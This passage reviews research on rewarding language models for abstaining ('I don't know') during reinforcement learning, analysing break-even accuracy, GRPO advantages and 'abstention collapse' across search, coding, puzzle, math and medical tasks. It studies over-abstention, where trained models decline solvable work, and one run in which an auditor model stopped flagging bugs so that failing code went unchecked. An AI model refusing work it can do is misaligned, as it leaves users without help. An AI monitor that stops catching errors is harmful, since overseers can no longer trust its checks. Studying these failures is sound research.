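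With γ = 1, a question with a 25% success rate pays 0.75 for abstaining, three times the average reward for an attempt. With γ = 0.2, 0.25^0.2 is 0.758, so abstaining pays 0.242 and an attempt pays slightly more, 0.25 on average. The break-even accuracy is therefore just under 25%, compared with 50% for γ = 1. (Zhang and colleagues compare the base reward with p^γ instead of p. That would put break-even at about 3%, below the lower limit, and abstaining would never pay. But an attempt's average reward is p.)

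These figures assume that a second component, a correction based on the whole batch, is zero. The method uses the average base reward in a batch as the expected abstention rate. If the model abstains more often than expected, the reward for abstaining falls, reaching −1 when all responses are abstentions. If it abstains less often, the reward rises, reaching +1 when none are. Suppose the expected rate is 30% and a question has a base reward of 0.4. If 65% of the batch abstains, halfway between the expected rate and 100%, the reward is −0.3, which is worse than the reward for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues smooth the correction over several steps so that it doesn't react to every fluctuation.

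| Start | γ | Break-even accuracy | Correct | Abstaining | Precision | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1 | 50% | 32.2% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 38.1 |
| From scratch | 0.5 | 38% | 38.1% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 45.9 |
| From scratch | 0.25 | 28% | 44.1% | 26.9% | 58.1% | 49.9 |
| From scratch | 0.2 | 25% | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% | 51.5 |
| From scratch | 0.125 | 19% | 48.7% | 10.4% | 53.7% | 51.1 |
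| Cold start | 1 | 50% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% | 56.1 |
| Cold start | 0.5 | 38% | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% | 56.8 |
| Cold start | 0.25 | 28% | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% | 57.3 |
| Cold start | 0.2 | 25% | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% | 58.5 |
| Cold start | 0.125 | 19% | 54.5% | 12.5% | 62.8% | 58.2 |

(Setting γ to 0 makes the base reward 0 and gives the results in the first table for a reward of 0.)

None of the from-scratch runs collapsed, and abstention rates settled within 20 to 30 training steps. The correction is probably the main reason, because with γ = 0.2 the base reward exceeds 0.05 on every question with an estimated success rate below 77%, and a fixed reward of 0.05 had already caused a collapse. But Zhang and colleagues never combined the correction with a fixed base reward, so their results don't show how much the question-by-question estimates add.

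Avoiding collapse didn't always preserve learning. Trained from scratch with γ = 1, the model declined more than a third of the questions, yet it was less precise on all three question collections than the model that answered nearly everything. An equally skilled model that declined its harder questions would have been more precise, so this one probably learned less about searching.

After a cold start, setting γ to 0.2 raised precision by 10.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points compared with the run that had no reward for abstaining. RA-F1 rose from 55.6 to 58.5. The paper reports this gain as 2.9% in one place, which is the difference in points, and as 5.2% in another, which is the increase relative to 55.6.

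AWA-RL's gain over a fixed reward is smaller. The cold-start model with γ = 0.25 abstained about as often as the one with a fixed reward of 0.20, and beat it by 2.1 points in accuracy and 1.5 in precision. Two runs from scratch, apparently with the same settings and no reward for abstaining, also differ by 2.1 points in accuracy. If we subtract wrong answers from correct ones, as in the previous section, the best AWA-RL model scores +29.9 and the best fixed-reward model +29.7. AWA-RL's clear advantage is that it can train a model to abstain from scratch.

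The abstentions didn't closely follow difficulty either. After a cold start with γ = 0.2, the model declined 34.1% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions but only 13.7% of those from MuSiQue. Yet the model trained without a reward for abstaining found MuSiQue harder, answering 39.2% of its questions correctly against 59.1% for 2WikiMultiHopQA. Perhaps failed searches on 2WikiMultiHopQA return nothing relevant, which makes them easier to recognize, while those on MuSiQue return plausible but wrong passages.

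### Other models and other tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter model on one kind of task. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that skipping the cold start doesn't always lead to a complete collapse. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without a cold start and gave it a fixed reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", ten times the amount that had caused the collapse above. The model abstained on 53.1% of the questions and got 30.6% right, whereas it got 45.1% right when trained with a reward for correctness alone. Liu and colleagues' reward gave partial credit to answers that overlapped with the reference answer, so a near miss could earn more than abstaining, which may be why the model still answered some questions.

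Liu and colleagues' own method, BAPO, rewards abstention only when no response in the group is correct, and mostly withholds that reward until accuracy levels off. With BAPO, the 3B model got 44.8% right and abstained on 16.8%. During a 14B model's training, abstention fell from 20% to 5% in the first 60 steps and later rose above 25%, once the reward was fully active.

Collapse can also happen without a long chain of actions. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to solve programming problems in a single response. Code that passed the tests earned a reward of 1, failing code earned 0, and abstaining earned 0.1. The trained model abstained on 97.5% of held-out problems and passed the tests on 1.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, it abstained on all 400.

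This model already had plenty of training in writing code, so prior skill doesn't guarantee protection. Agarwal and colleagues trained another version differently from the same starting model, and it passed 42% of the held-out problems when they forced it to answer all of them. Answering was therefore worth about four times as much as abstaining. They trained with 12,000 updates, each on a handful of problems, whereas Zhang and colleagues' runs had about 100 large ones. This difference may matter, given the KARL result with small batches, but Agarwal and colleagues ran each set-up only once.

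In another of their runs, abstaining also earned 0.1, but the coding model didn't collapse. A second model, the auditor, looked for bugs, and the coding model lost a point for failing code if the auditor caught the error but earned 0.1 if it didn't. The auditor soon stopped flagging almost anything, so failing code earned as much as abstaining, and the rewards no longer pushed the coding model toward collapse. It kept answering, and 59.8% of its responses were failing code.

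The version that passed 42% came from a third set-up, which switched among eight reward tables according to measured results. This version abstained often, but mostly on problems it would have failed. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer, its code failed on 86% of the problems it had declined, compared with 58% of all problems.

For agents that act on a computer, abstaining means ending the task. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026), agents that click and type can choose a "terminate" action when instructions make no sense or don't fit what is on the screen. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates impossible tasks by removing tools that every successful attempt had used. Justified abstention is easier to identify on such tasks because the experimenter knows in advance that an attempt will fail.

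OpenAI has tried rewarding a model's attempt and its admission of failure separately. According to the news article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the company trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its response, describing where it had fallen short of its instructions. A reward model scored the confession for completeness and accuracy. Because the confession comes after the response, the model can attempt the task and still admit failure.

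## Scaling the abstention reward by the model's success rate

AWA-RL uses success rates estimated before training, but each GRPO group can provide an up-to-date estimate without extra sampling. Pan and colleagues use this estimate in TIAR (trajectory-informed advantage reweighting), which encourages abstention when most of the group's attempts fail and discourages it when most succeed.

Let p be the share of a group's attempts that are correct, leaving out the abstentions. Under the ternary reward with a penalty of 1, an attempt earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. A model that abstains avoids an expected loss of 1 − p and gives up an expected gain of p. Pan and colleagues take the difference as the right reward for abstaining:

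(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

This is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. They argue that the ternary reward, which always gives 0 for abstaining, treats all questions as equally difficult. But the model chooses between that 0 and an attempt worth 2p − 1, which already depends on difficulty. Abstaining beats attempting by 0 − (2p − 1), which is also 1 − 2p. Using 1 − 2p as the reward therefore counts the same benefit twice:

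(1 − 2p) − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − 2p)

| Success rate p | Average reward of an attempt | Gain from abstaining, ternary reward | Gain from abstaining, reward of 1 − 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

Break-even accuracy stays at 50%, but the gap between the expected reward for answering and the reward for abstaining doubles above and below that point. A correct answer still earns 2 points more than a wrong one, so training now puts more weight on whether the model answers and less on whether the answer is right.

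### Protecting the rare correct answer

Take the group from the first section again, with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. One attempt in six succeeds, so abstaining earns 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 instead of 0. That raises the group mean from −0.5 to −0.33 and the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.87. The correct answer now stands less far above a higher mean, and GRPO divides that distance by a larger number. Its advantage falls by more than a quarter:

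| Response | Number in group | Ternary reward | 1 − 2p as the reward | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +2.12 | +1.54 | +2.12 |
| Wrong | 5 | −0.71 | −0.77 | −0.71 |
| Abstaining | 2 | +0.71 | +1.15 | +1.37 |

Pan and colleagues call this the coupling problem. It weakens the signal from correct answers on hard questions, where correct answers are rarest. TIAR avoids it by first computing the ordinary ternary advantages and then adding 1 − 2p only to the advantages of abstentions.

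The last column shows that the correct answer keeps its full advantage over the wrong ones, so the model still learns which attempts are better. But each abstention gets an even larger advantage than when the reward is 1 − 2p, so TIAR does nothing to keep the model attempting hard questions.

The two versions differ most in groups with no correct answer. Yang and colleagues proved that dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the size of the reward gap between errors and abstentions. Putting 1 − 2p directly into the reward therefore changes nothing in these groups. With two abstentions and six errors, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 with or without that term. TIAR makes its adjustment after the division, so the division doesn't cancel it, and the advantage rises to +2.73. Gao and colleagues blamed these groups for the abstention trap.

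Yang and colleagues also saw the effect of the division when they trained search agents. With a penalty of 0.1, for which break-even accuracy is 9%, the agents abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. When the researchers subtracted the mean without dividing, the size of the penalty controlled abstention as intended.

### What Pan and colleagues measured

They trained Llama on the CRAG questions and tested it on AbstentionBench, 31 question sets including false premises, outdated information and questions nobody can answer. Their main measure was abstention F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

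Compared with the ternary reward, putting 1 − 2p directly into the reward lowered accuracy from 67.07% to 66.31% and raised abstention F1 from 72.45 to 72.60. Accuracy fell on 16 question sets and rose on 6, while F1 rose on 13 and fell on 13.

TIAR's results are about as close to the ternary model's. It had the higher F1 on 17 of the 31 sets, and a fair coin would do at least that well about 36% of the time. Its accuracy averaged 72.6%, against 72.7% for the ternary model. (That is the same ternary model as above, so the two averages presumably cover different sets.)

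Each figure comes from a single training run, and another experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests how much runs can vary. They multiplied TIAR's adjustment by 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, was 54%, 37%, 56% and 55% respectively. They conclude that a small adjustment destabilizes training, but chance seems at least as likely, since it is hard to see why 0.3 would do so much harm when 0.5 does none. If the drop was due to chance, we can learn very little from a loss of 0.76 points.

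The experiments also don't show whether TIAR makes collapse more or less likely, because the ternary reward didn't cause a collapse in this short training run. Judging by the arithmetic for groups without a correct answer, TIAR would probably make collapse worse in a setting like Gao and colleagues' NaturalQuestions runs.

### Labels instead of success rates

A low success rate can mean that a question has no answer, or only that the model hasn't found the answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) bases the reward on labels in the training data that record which questions are answerable. One of its unanswerable examples defines a positive number x by cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y without defining y.

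| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | none exists | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing |

Responses also earn a point for correct formatting. On an answerable question, abstaining scores lower than a wrong answer, no matter how rarely the model succeeds. A group of seven wrong answers and one abstention therefore pushes the model toward answering, whereas the ternary reward and TIAR push it toward abstaining.

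Liang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a cold start and then trained it on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On their test set, which covers many subjects, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. For answerable questions, the share answered correctly rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, while abstention rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%.

The result looks better against the untrained model than against a version trained without unanswerable questions, which got 67.5% of the answerable ones right and abstained on 0.5%. Including unanswerable questions therefore raised abstention on answerable ones by about 20 percentage points, while correct answers fell by 10.3 points and wrong answers by 9.6. This happened even though abstaining on an answerable question lost the model a point of reward in training.

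Abstention spilled over to answerable questions much more when there was no penalty for declining them. When Liang and colleagues gave "I don't know" the same reward of 0 as a wrong answer, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions and got 46.1% right, fewer than before training. A penalty of 0.5 reduced abstention on these questions to 22.8%, and a penalty of 1 reduced it to 20.4%. These two rates are close, as we might expect, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the two penalties equivalent in any group that contains only equally well-formatted errors and abstentions.

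### When no attempt in the sample succeeds

Several methods treat a question as beyond the model if no response in its group is correct. KARL uses groups of eight responses. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use 16 in *REIN* and note that the result depends on the current policy and the number of samples, so it can't show that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

If 5% of a model's attempts at a question succeed, eight attempts all fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸). If half of the responses abstain, each response has a 2.5% chance of being a correct answer, and a group of eight contains no correct answer 82% of the time. The model is as capable as before, but the question looks harder because the model tried it less often.

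| Share of responses that attempt the question | Groups with no success, at a 5% success rate | Success rate at which half of the groups contain a success |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 8% |
| One in two | 82% | 17% |
| One in eight | 95% | 66% |

The last column shows that the test is harder to pass when the model abstains more often. If the model always attempts the question, a success rate of 8% is enough for the test to classify the question as solvable half of the time. If it attempts the question in only one response out of eight, it needs a success rate of 66% for the same result. When a group that fails the test contains both attempts and abstentions, the update makes the model abstain more, which makes the next test harder to pass.

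Larger groups help, as Gao and colleagues found with KARL, but they don't eliminate the feedback loop. If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, a group of 16 responses has a 44% chance of containing no successes when the model always attempts the question, and a 67% chance when it attempts half the time.

Huang and colleagues checked their trained model's abstentions by sampling 64 responses to each question. Depending on the benchmark, 17% to 22% of the abstentions were on questions the model solved at least once. Not all of these were mistakes, since one success in 64 suggests a success rate of about 2%, and at that rate abstaining is better under any substantial penalty for wrong answers. The check can also miss solvable questions, because a model with a 1% success rate on a question fails all 64 attempts 53% of the time.

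*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) defends the group test. The paper uses eight responses without tools to find out whether a model needs its tools for a question. The questions that passed averaged about five correct responses out of eight, so few of them passed by a lucky guess. But this is not evidence about the questions that failed, which are the ones a model would learn to abstain on.

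TIAR's estimate largely avoids this loop because p is the success rate among attempts only. If the model starts abstaining at random half of the time, the estimate gets noisier but is still right on average. But a model that reasons first might abstain when its reasoning goes badly and answer only when it goes well, which would bias p upward. If it answers in two of eight responses and both answers are correct, p is 1, and TIAR lowers the advantage of each of the six abstentions by a full point, even if all six answers would have been wrong.

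### Estimates made before training

Another way to avoid the loop is to estimate success rates before training, using a model that doesn't abstain, as Zhang and colleagues did for AWA-RL. They justify the extra computation by arguing that it gives an unbiased estimate. The estimate is unbiased for that model, but it becomes less accurate for the model being trained as training goes on. Suppose the model solves a question 10% of the time before training and 60% of the time after some practice. With AWA-RL's courage factor at 1 and no batch correction, abstaining would still earn 0.9, while an attempt would earn only 0.6 on average.

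Success rates can change quickly during training. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on grade-school mathematics with a penalty that put break-even accuracy at 75%. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, and within 40 steps more than 75% were. Some of that rise could have come from declining hard problems, since the figure covers only problems the model answered. Even so, an estimate from before training would have put the average problem below break-even.

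The developer can keep estimates of the success rate current and unaffected by abstention by regularly sampling responses from the model during training with abstention forbidden. The tool-use study similarly samples responses without tools throughout training. This takes extra computation, and detecting success rates of a few percent would require a fairly large number of responses.

### Matching the reward to the question

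For questions that have no answer, a reward based on labels is better. Practice cannot help the model answer them, and the developer can also reward it for explaining what is missing. A success-rate reward would also favor abstaining on these questions, since p is always 0, but it gives the same reward for abstaining on a solvable problem that the model has not yet solved.

An abstention reward of 1 − 2p is a poor fit for hard problems that the model could learn, because it is highest when p is 0, where the model most needs practice. Liang and colleagues' reward for answerable questions suits these problems better because failed attempts never make abstention more attractive. However, it also teaches the model to guess at answerable questions it will never learn, such as strangers' birthdays. A reward based on the success rate makes sense for those questions, but only after practice has stopped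 helping.

A developer can use both kinds of reward in one training run by giving the model two ways to decline. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one tag for unsolvable problems and another for problems beyond the model's capacity. A correct "unsolvable" tag earns 1 point, and a false one loses half a point. The reward for the "beyond capacity" tag depends on how far the group's success rate falls below a target. The unsolvable problems include mazes in which a program blocks a junction shared by every path, then searches to confirm that no path remains.

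This training raised the share of solvable test problems that Qwen3-4B solved from 43.4% to 69.4%, and the share of unsolvable ones it recognized from 38.8% to 87.5%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved much less at solving, from 23.0% to 25.5%, but its recognition of unsolvable problems rose from 41.7% to 76.4%. On the easy mazes, it identified 95.2% of the blocked ones but solved none of the others, so it may have been calling most mazes unsolvable. Even with accurate labels, a model can abstain too often if it doesn't learn to distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

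Peng and colleagues also found that penalizing false "unsolvable" tags without including any unsolvable problems made the model stop declining altogether. The reward for "beyond capacity" follows the current success rate, so it can still discourage practice on problems the model could learn to solve. Delaying that reward until accuracy levels off, as Liu and colleagues mostly did with their search agents, would reduce this risk.

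## Logic puzzles under rising penalties for error

Most of the ternary-reward experiments so far set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 point. Mohamadi and colleagues trained the same model six times, with the penalty, λ, set at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. At moderate penalties the model learned to decline mainly the hard puzzles. At 10 it came close to declining everything, then recovered only on the easy puzzles, and at 20 it declined everything.

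The model was Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and the task was Knights and Knaves. Each inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out which is which from their statements. In one easy puzzle, Eurydice says that Victoria is both a knight and a knave. This can't be true, so Eurydice is a knave. Victoria says that Eurydice is not a knave, so Victoria is a knave too. The puzzles had five to seven inhabitants, which gave 32 to 128 possible answers, so a blind guess rarely worked. About a third of the puzzles were hard, with nested "if" and "if and only if" clauses.

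Each run went once through 80,000 puzzles in 312 steps, with eight responses per puzzle. Training used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, with no KL penalty. The prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it wasn't confident.

### Collapse at a penalty of 20

Mohamadi and colleagues report that wrong answers fell from about 15% without a penalty to below 2% at penalties of 1, 2 and 5. They also scored the trained models under penalties other than their own. From those scores we can work out roughly how often four of the models were right and wrong, and what they would earn under the two highest penalties:

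| λ in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstaining | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | about 0% | −0.76 | −2.36 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.6% | 34% | +0.60 | +0.55 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.2% | 40% | +0.58 | +0.56 |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 20, abstaining on everything was not the best policy available to a small model, even though break-even accuracy is 95%. The model trained at λ = 10 made about one error in 300 answers and would have earned +0.56 per puzzle under the penalty of 20 (last column). Both models had the same starting weights and training puzzles, so training at λ = 20 could have reached a much better policy. The run is therefore an abstention collapse and not just the result of a cautious choice of λ.

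The model trained at λ = 10 may also have been slightly too cautious, because the λ = 5 model scores a little higher under the penalty of 10. But the difference is small, and Mohamadi and colleagues attribute such mismatches to randomness and imperfect optimization.

Raising λ increases the size of the rewards as well as the break-even accuracy. The reward gap between a correct and a wrong answer grows from 1 point at λ = 0 to 21 points at λ = 20. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide this difference out, so each error has a much larger advantage, in absolute terms, at λ = 20. The optimizer rescales its updates and the researchers capped the size of the gradient, which would have absorbed some of the increase. Training with all rewards divided by 1 + λ would show how much of the collapse came from the size of the rewards.

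### Near-collapse and recovery at a penalty of 10

In the run at λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell to 10% by step 300. On hard puzzles it stayed above 95%. Since a third of the puzzles were hard, this gives an overall abstention rate of about 40% at the end. (These are the figures in the paper's current version. An earlier version put the peak on easy puzzles at 90% in the text and 97% in a caption, and one of its other captions gave a final overall rate of 20–30%, which doesn't fit the other figures.)

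Mohamadi and colleagues call this a "transient crisis" and take the recovery as evidence that the model was learning when to answer and when to abstain, not forgetting how to solve puzzles. The model may have recovered because it was still attempting some easy puzzles. Each step used 256 puzzles and 2,048 responses, about 1,365 of them to easy puzzles. Even at 97% abstention, roughly 40 of those 1,365 responses were attempts.

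In a group with seven abstentions and one attempt, the attempt has an advantage of +0.875 if it is correct and −8.75 if it is wrong. The penalty for an error is ten times as large as the gain from a success, so answering becomes more common only if there are more than ten successes for every failure. On easy puzzles, the remaining attempts must have become that reliable, since the final model was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered.

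At λ = 20, the same recovery would have required more than 20 successes per error. The model probably stopped attempting the puzzles before it reached that ratio. Once every response is an abstention, accuracy can't improve, and there was no KL penalty to pull the model back toward its starting behavior.

### The cost of running out of tokens

The length limit also put hard puzzles at a disadvantage in these runs. The researchers cut off responses at 4,096 tokens, and a response that reached the limit lost λ points as a wrong answer and another 0.5λ for breaking the required format. Before training, Qwen reached the limit on about 25% of its attempts at easy puzzles and 90% of its attempts at hard ones.

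If a share c of attempts hits the limit and every other attempt is correct, the average score of an attempt is

(1 − c) − 1.5λc

This is positive only when c is below 1/(1 + 1.5λ).

| λ | Points lost at the token limit | Highest share of cut-off attempts at which answering can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12% |
| 10 | 15 | 6% |
| 20 | 30 | 3% |

On hard puzzles, 90% of responses initially hit the length limit, so attempting an answer lost points on average at every penalty, even if the model never made a logical mistake. On easy puzzles, the initial rate of 25% was low enough at λ = 1 but four times too high at λ = 10. The model began to reason more briefly and to give up more often. Average response length fell from more than 3,000 tokens to between 1,200 and 2,200, and fewer than 1% of responses hit the limit after 100 steps.

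Mohamadi and colleagues present the shorter responses as a benefit, since they reduce computing costs by 25–30% at penalties of 1 and 2. But the model may sometimes have abstained because its response was getting long, not because it risked a wrong answer. The prompt encouraged this by telling it to abstain if it couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. Of 44 abstentions the researchers read, 59% cited time or effort ("This is taking too long"), 23% said the puzzle was too hard, and 14% described a logical dead end. These stated reasons may not be the real ones, and the wording was similar whether or not a model trained with a lower penalty could solve the puzzle.

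A run with a longer limit, or without the extra 0.5λ, would show how much this mattered. But heavy abstention doesn't depend on it. In later experiments on medical questions, the researchers first taught the model to finish within the limit, using a short warm-up that rewarded correct answers and penalized badly formatted or cut-off responses. When they then trained it at λ = 10, it still abstained on 99.6% of the questions.

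### Whether the models lost ability

To test whether an abstaining model could have answered, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again. They repeated the same prompt until the model gave an answer, up to 64 times, and kept the first answer. For the λ = 1 model, the results changed as follows:

| | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 77.5% | 19.5% | 3.0% |
| Asked up to 64 times | 92.5% | 0.5% | 7.0% |

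(The 3% of wrong answers is above the reported 2%, perhaps because this test sampled responses at random while the validation runs always took the most probable token.)

Re-asking produced answers to another 19% of the puzzles, and about four in five of these answers were correct. Each puzzle had at least 32 possible solutions, so luck can't explain that. Even if all the failures (7.5% of the puzzles) were on hard puzzles, the model would have solved more than three quarters of the hard ones. The model trained without a penalty got about 85% right, and 88% when the researchers took a majority vote over its responses.

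The λ = 1 model may still have been right to abstain the first time. It may have abstained only when its reasoning stalled, and forcing an answer then could have produced a much lower success rate.

There is some evidence that the model trained at λ = 10 abstains too often on individual puzzles. The researchers list five puzzles on which it was unusually selective. It declined one of them 72% of the time and never got it wrong, while the model trained without a penalty solved it in every attempt. It declined another every time, while the model trained without a penalty solved it in 87.5% of attempts. Only the first case looks like a mistake under the reward, because 87.5% accuracy on the second puzzle is below the 91% needed to break even.

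These results don't show whether the λ = 10 model would have learned the hard puzzles if it had kept attempting them, but the run without a penalty offers partial evidence. At the start of that run, at most 10% of attempts at hard puzzles could succeed, because the other 90% ran out of tokens. By the end, the model was right on at least half of the hard puzzles, even if we assume that all of its errors were on them. So practice helped a lot, and the λ = 10 model went without most of it. But at λ = 10, answering is worthwhile only if accuracy is above 91%, and it is unclear from these results whether practice would have raised it that far.

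### Harder mathematics and medical questions

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.8%, but it also reduced correct answers from 88.5% to 62.9%. Abstention rose from almost nothing to 34.4%. The run at λ = 10 again went through an unstable period of high abstention before settling.

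For each model, they took the problems it declined in at least half of 16 attempts and looked up how the λ = 0 model had done on them:

| λ in training | Problems mostly declined, out of 2,538 | Accuracy of the λ = 0 model on them | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 34% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 41% | 67% |
| 5 | 321 | 55% | 83% |
| 10 | 878 | 75% | 91% |

In every row, abstaining on the whole set scores better than answering it with the λ = 0 model. But an average of 75% can include many problems that the λ = 0 model solves every time, and declining those would still be over-abstention. A count of the declined problems on which that model's accuracy is above break-even would be more informative.

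On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, Qwen3-1.7B was right about half the time without a penalty. The share of questions it answered fell to 54% at λ = 1, 21% at λ = 2 and 7% at λ = 5, and it nearly stopped answering at λ = 10. Abstaining is much easier to justify here than in the similar λ = 20 result on the puzzles. The λ = 5 model was right on 87% of the questions it answered, below the 91% needed at λ = 10, so it would score −0.03 under that penalty. Unlike on the puzzles, no other model in the experiment has a better policy than always abstaining.

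### Changing the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, also trained models on MedMCQA, but they kept the penalty for errors at 1 point and varied the reward for abstaining. A reward of r for abstaining has the same break-even accuracy as a ternary reward with λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r). The models were IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B:

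| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Break-even accuracy | Granite: correct | Granite: abstaining | Qwen: correct | Qwen: abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 38% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 15.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41.0% |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen got 67.5% when they had to answer. Granite's abstention rate jumped once the break-even accuracy rose above its accuracy, while Qwen's accuracy stayed above break-even throughout and it never stopped answering. This fits the idea that collapse happens only when answering every question scores worse than abstaining.

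Granite's 100% abstention was less clearly a mistake. With an abstention reward of 0.3, the policy it learned at a reward of 0 would score 0.32, while always abstaining would score 0.30. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so this difference is weak evidence that always abstaining was worse.

Their results on MATH are a clearer case of collapse. Granite almost never abstained on these problems before training. After reinforcement learning alone, with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it answered every problem and got 66% right. The researchers then tried adding a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, which taught the model to respond "I don't know" to questions it had previously got wrong. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, this version declined 96.1% of the problems and got 1.9% right. It scored about 0 on average, while the version that never abstained would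 have scored 0.32 under the same reward.

The supervised stage seems to have made the model worse at solving the problems as well as more likely to abstain. When the penalty for abstaining was 0.95 points, almost as large as the penalty for an error, the model answered about 95% of the problems but got only 25.2% right, compared with 46% before any training. Jha and colleagues estimate that about 60% of responses were abstentions after the supervised stage, and they suggest limiting abstentions to 20–30% of the supervised examples. But on MedMCQA, the same procedure led to only 7% abstention when the reward for abstaining was 0, compared with 78% from reinforcement learning alone. The paper doesn't explain this reversal.

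### Changing the stated threshold and the group size

A developer might prefer one model that adjusts to whatever confidence threshold the user states. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B to do this on 504 trivia questions, which it answered from memory without reasoning. The prompt gave a threshold t of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90. A correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong answer lost t, and abstaining earned 0. These thresholds correspond to λ values of 1.5, 3 and 9, but the gap between a correct and a wrong answer is always 1 point, so a higher threshold doesn't make the rewards larger.

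They compared four ways of training, with three runs of each, and tested the models at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. They also left the original model unchanged and filtered its answers in two ways. One filter used the original model's own estimate that an answer was correct, adjusted on separate questions. The other, a "selector", was a copy of the model trained to judge whether answers were correct. The table shows results on TriviaQA:

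| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Groups of four, one threshold per question | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 |
| Groups of eight, one threshold per question | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 |
| Groups of eight, all three thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Groups of eight, all three thresholds in the prompt, reward fixed at t = 0.75 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |
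| Original model with filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Original model with selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious but did not cause a collapse. However, the resulting policies scored about the same as always abstaining. Increasing the group size from four to eight raised the average score by 0.008 (99% interval −0.023 to +0.034), and the smaller groups did better in one of the three pairs of runs. The other two comparisons between training methods were also inconclusive.

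Larger groups should help in principle, because the threshold affects training only through groups that contain both answers and abstentions. If all responses are answers, raising t lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean removes the change. If each response independently had a 79% chance of being an answer, about 40% of groups of four would consist only of answers, compared with 16% of groups of eight. The true shares are probably higher because abstentions cluster on particular questions.

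Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 also had little effect, reducing the share of questions answered by about 2 percentage points whether or not the reward had varied with the threshold during training. Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar result on MATH, where a model trained with varying penalties behaved much like one trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, their average.

The selector clearly beat the filter on TriviaQA in all three runs. On NQ-Open, a version of NaturalQuestions that it hadn't trained on, it scored −0.012, slightly worse than always abstaining. Because the selector works on finished answers, a developer can make it stricter without reducing the number of attempts the answering model makes in training. However, Terven and colleagues didn't train the answering model in their experiment, so its answers didn't improve.

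## Why a KL penalty does not stop the collapse

The logic-puzzle run that collapsed at λ = 20 had no KL penalty, but the KARL run that ended in complete abstention had one, with a coefficient of 0.001. Bottman and Oblomkov used the same coefficient in their experiment on grade-school mathematics. In both of their runs that deducted about 9.4 points for an error, the model ended up abstaining on at least 99% of held-out problems, including every problem it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training.

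Che and colleagues argue that raising this small coefficient would not stop the collapse at any value in the usual range, which they put at 0.001 to 0.05. Their theory treats answering as a single yes-or-no decision, so they can write down both the push from the reward and the pull from the KL penalty.

### A mixture of easy and hard problems

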